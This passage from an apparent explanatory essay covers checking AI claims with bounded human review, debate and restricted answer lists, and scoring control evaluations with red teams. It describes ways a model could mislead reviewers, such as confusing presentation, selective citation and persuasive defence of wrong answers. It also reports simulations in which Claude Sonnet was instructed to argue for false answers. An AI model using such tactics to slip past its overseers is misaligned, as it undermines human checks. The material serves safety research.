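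A review can therefore have both a minimum and a maximum length. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, each correctly performed check lets a false claim pass at most 20 percent of the time. The reviewer begins at 98.5 percent accuracy and loses a tenth of a percentage point with every check. To accept false claims at most 10 percent of the time and true ones at least 80 percent of the time, the review needs between 2 and 11 checks. With weaker checks, the minimum can be higher than the maximum, and then no length meets both targets.

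Fatigue limits the review further. If a person can manage only 20 checks before losing concentration, the 100-requirement schedule can never pass, however good it is. Splitting a fixed amount of effort among more checks also leaves less for each one. Small checks can still be worthwhile if they are much easier. In Zhang and colleagues' example with 20-by-20 matrices, the guaranteed upper limit on the chance of accepting a false claim is 6.2 percent if the reviewer multiplies the matrices directly, and 3.3 percent if the reviewer spends the same total effort on five random checks. These numbers assume a model of effort that no experiment with reviewers has tested.

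The model's strategy still matters for *c*, which has to hold whatever the model writes. A model could cite the correct records but present them so confusingly that the organiser misses an overlap, so the average accuracy of volunteers reading ordinary answers wouldn't establish *c*. A control evaluation could help, with a red team that tries to make people carry out checks wrongly. Grading would be easy because the right result of each check is known, but the testers would again be unsure whether a better attacker could do more damage.

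Zhang and colleagues ran their simulations with models instead of people. In two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended a wrong answer to each of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, and a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned it and decided whether to accept the answer. Haiku accepted 12 of the wrong answers, or 6.1 percent. When Sonnet was also told that its opponent was a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18, or 9.1 percent. The difference could be due to chance.

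On harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where Sonnet gave its own best answers, Haiku accepted 32 percent of the answers that were initially wrong and 25 percent of those that were initially right. A reviewer can evidently ask many questions without learning much from the replies. But Haiku chose its own questions and followed no rule about how much evidence to collect, so these rates don't test the mathematical guarantee.

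### Claims that depend on human judgement

Unlike the schedule, a recommendation about crop trials has no exact list of requirements. The foundation could check the yields and budgets that the model cites, but the model could cite only correct figures and still favour the worse trial. Zhang and colleagues limit their guarantees to claims with a definite truth value and checks that a person can carry out, which excludes many fuzzy tasks.

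Another approach allows for human judgement by treating a task as a long calculation in which some steps require a person to answer a question. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proved that with two competing AI systems, a fixed amount of human judgement is enough to verify such a calculation, however long it is. Like the debates with human judges, this works only if one of the two systems argues for the truth.

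*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need the second system when a few wrong judgements can't change the result. Suppose a recommendation combines 1,000 expert judgements and would stay the same unless more than 50 of them changed. To reverse it, a model would have to misreport more than 50. Asking the experts 60 randomly chosen questions again would then have at least a 95 percent chance of finding a misreported judgement. The full method also makes the model prove that it combined the judgements correctly, which is harder when later questions depend on earlier answers.

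No such method can work for every calculation, because if the result depends on every judgement being right, the verifier has to check them all. Reviewing a legal contract with one disastrous clause is such a task unless someone builds in redundancy. Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest rephrasing the question or taking a majority vote of several people. But if the experts share a mistaken belief, the proof guarantees only that the model reported that belief faithfully.

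### Comparing the three kinds of evidence

The table compares the two restrictions with a proved bound on human review and with an ordinary safeguard, such as a second specialist, that has been tested in a control evaluation.

| Approach | What it assumes | Which questions it allows | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of permitted answers | Every answer on the list is safe, and so is any series of them | Questions whose possible answers people can write down beforehand | Explanations, and any good option that nobody listed |
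| Rewarding only hidden answers | The model wants the reward and can't tamper with the scoring | Questions with an outcome that a program can measure | Some hidden answers, and predictions that ignore their own effects |
| A proved bound on human review | The checks cover the whole claim, and people carry them out reliably whatever the model writes | Claims that people can break into checkable parts | Many checks, and some true claims rejected |
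| A tested safeguard | The red team attacks as well as the model could, and the grader recognises success | Any question, but the test covers only those with known answers | The safeguard's own delays and rejections, and the cost of the test |

Only the tested safeguard allows someone to ask an open question, such as what to study next, and get a full answer, but it also has the weakest guarantee. For a decision as important as one about the foundation's £50 million endowment, it would be better to give up some of the model's usefulness and ask a narrower question.

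### Testing a restricted system

A restriction can also make a control evaluation easier to score. If the model may only name one of the five finished trials, which produced 40, 36, 20, 10 and 2 useful findings, and may not give reasons, the red team no longer has to search for the most misleading argument. The testers can show each of the five possible answers to a group of officers and record which trials they fund. Apart from sampling error, the worst of the five results is the worst that any model could achieve on that question with those officers.

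The grader's work is easier too. The model can't mislead through emphasis or omission, and it can't invent a sixth trial whose results nobody knows. The best answer on the list is an obvious baseline, so if the officers fund the trial with 2 findings, the loss is 38 findings. These advantages apply to one question at a time. Ten questions with five options each have nearly 10 million possible series of answers, so a red team would again have to choose which ones to try.

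The testers also have to measure what the foundation loses by restricting an honest model. A model that can only name a trial can't suggest the cheap change that would double its findings, or talk an officer out of a mistake. Suppose that officers get an average of 38 useful findings with full advice from an honest model, and 36 when the model can only choose from the list. If the model is attacking, they get 15 with full advice and 25 with the list. Using the list therefore loses 2 findings if the model is honest and saves 10 if it is attacking, so on average it is worth using if the chance that the model is attacking is more than 1 in 6.
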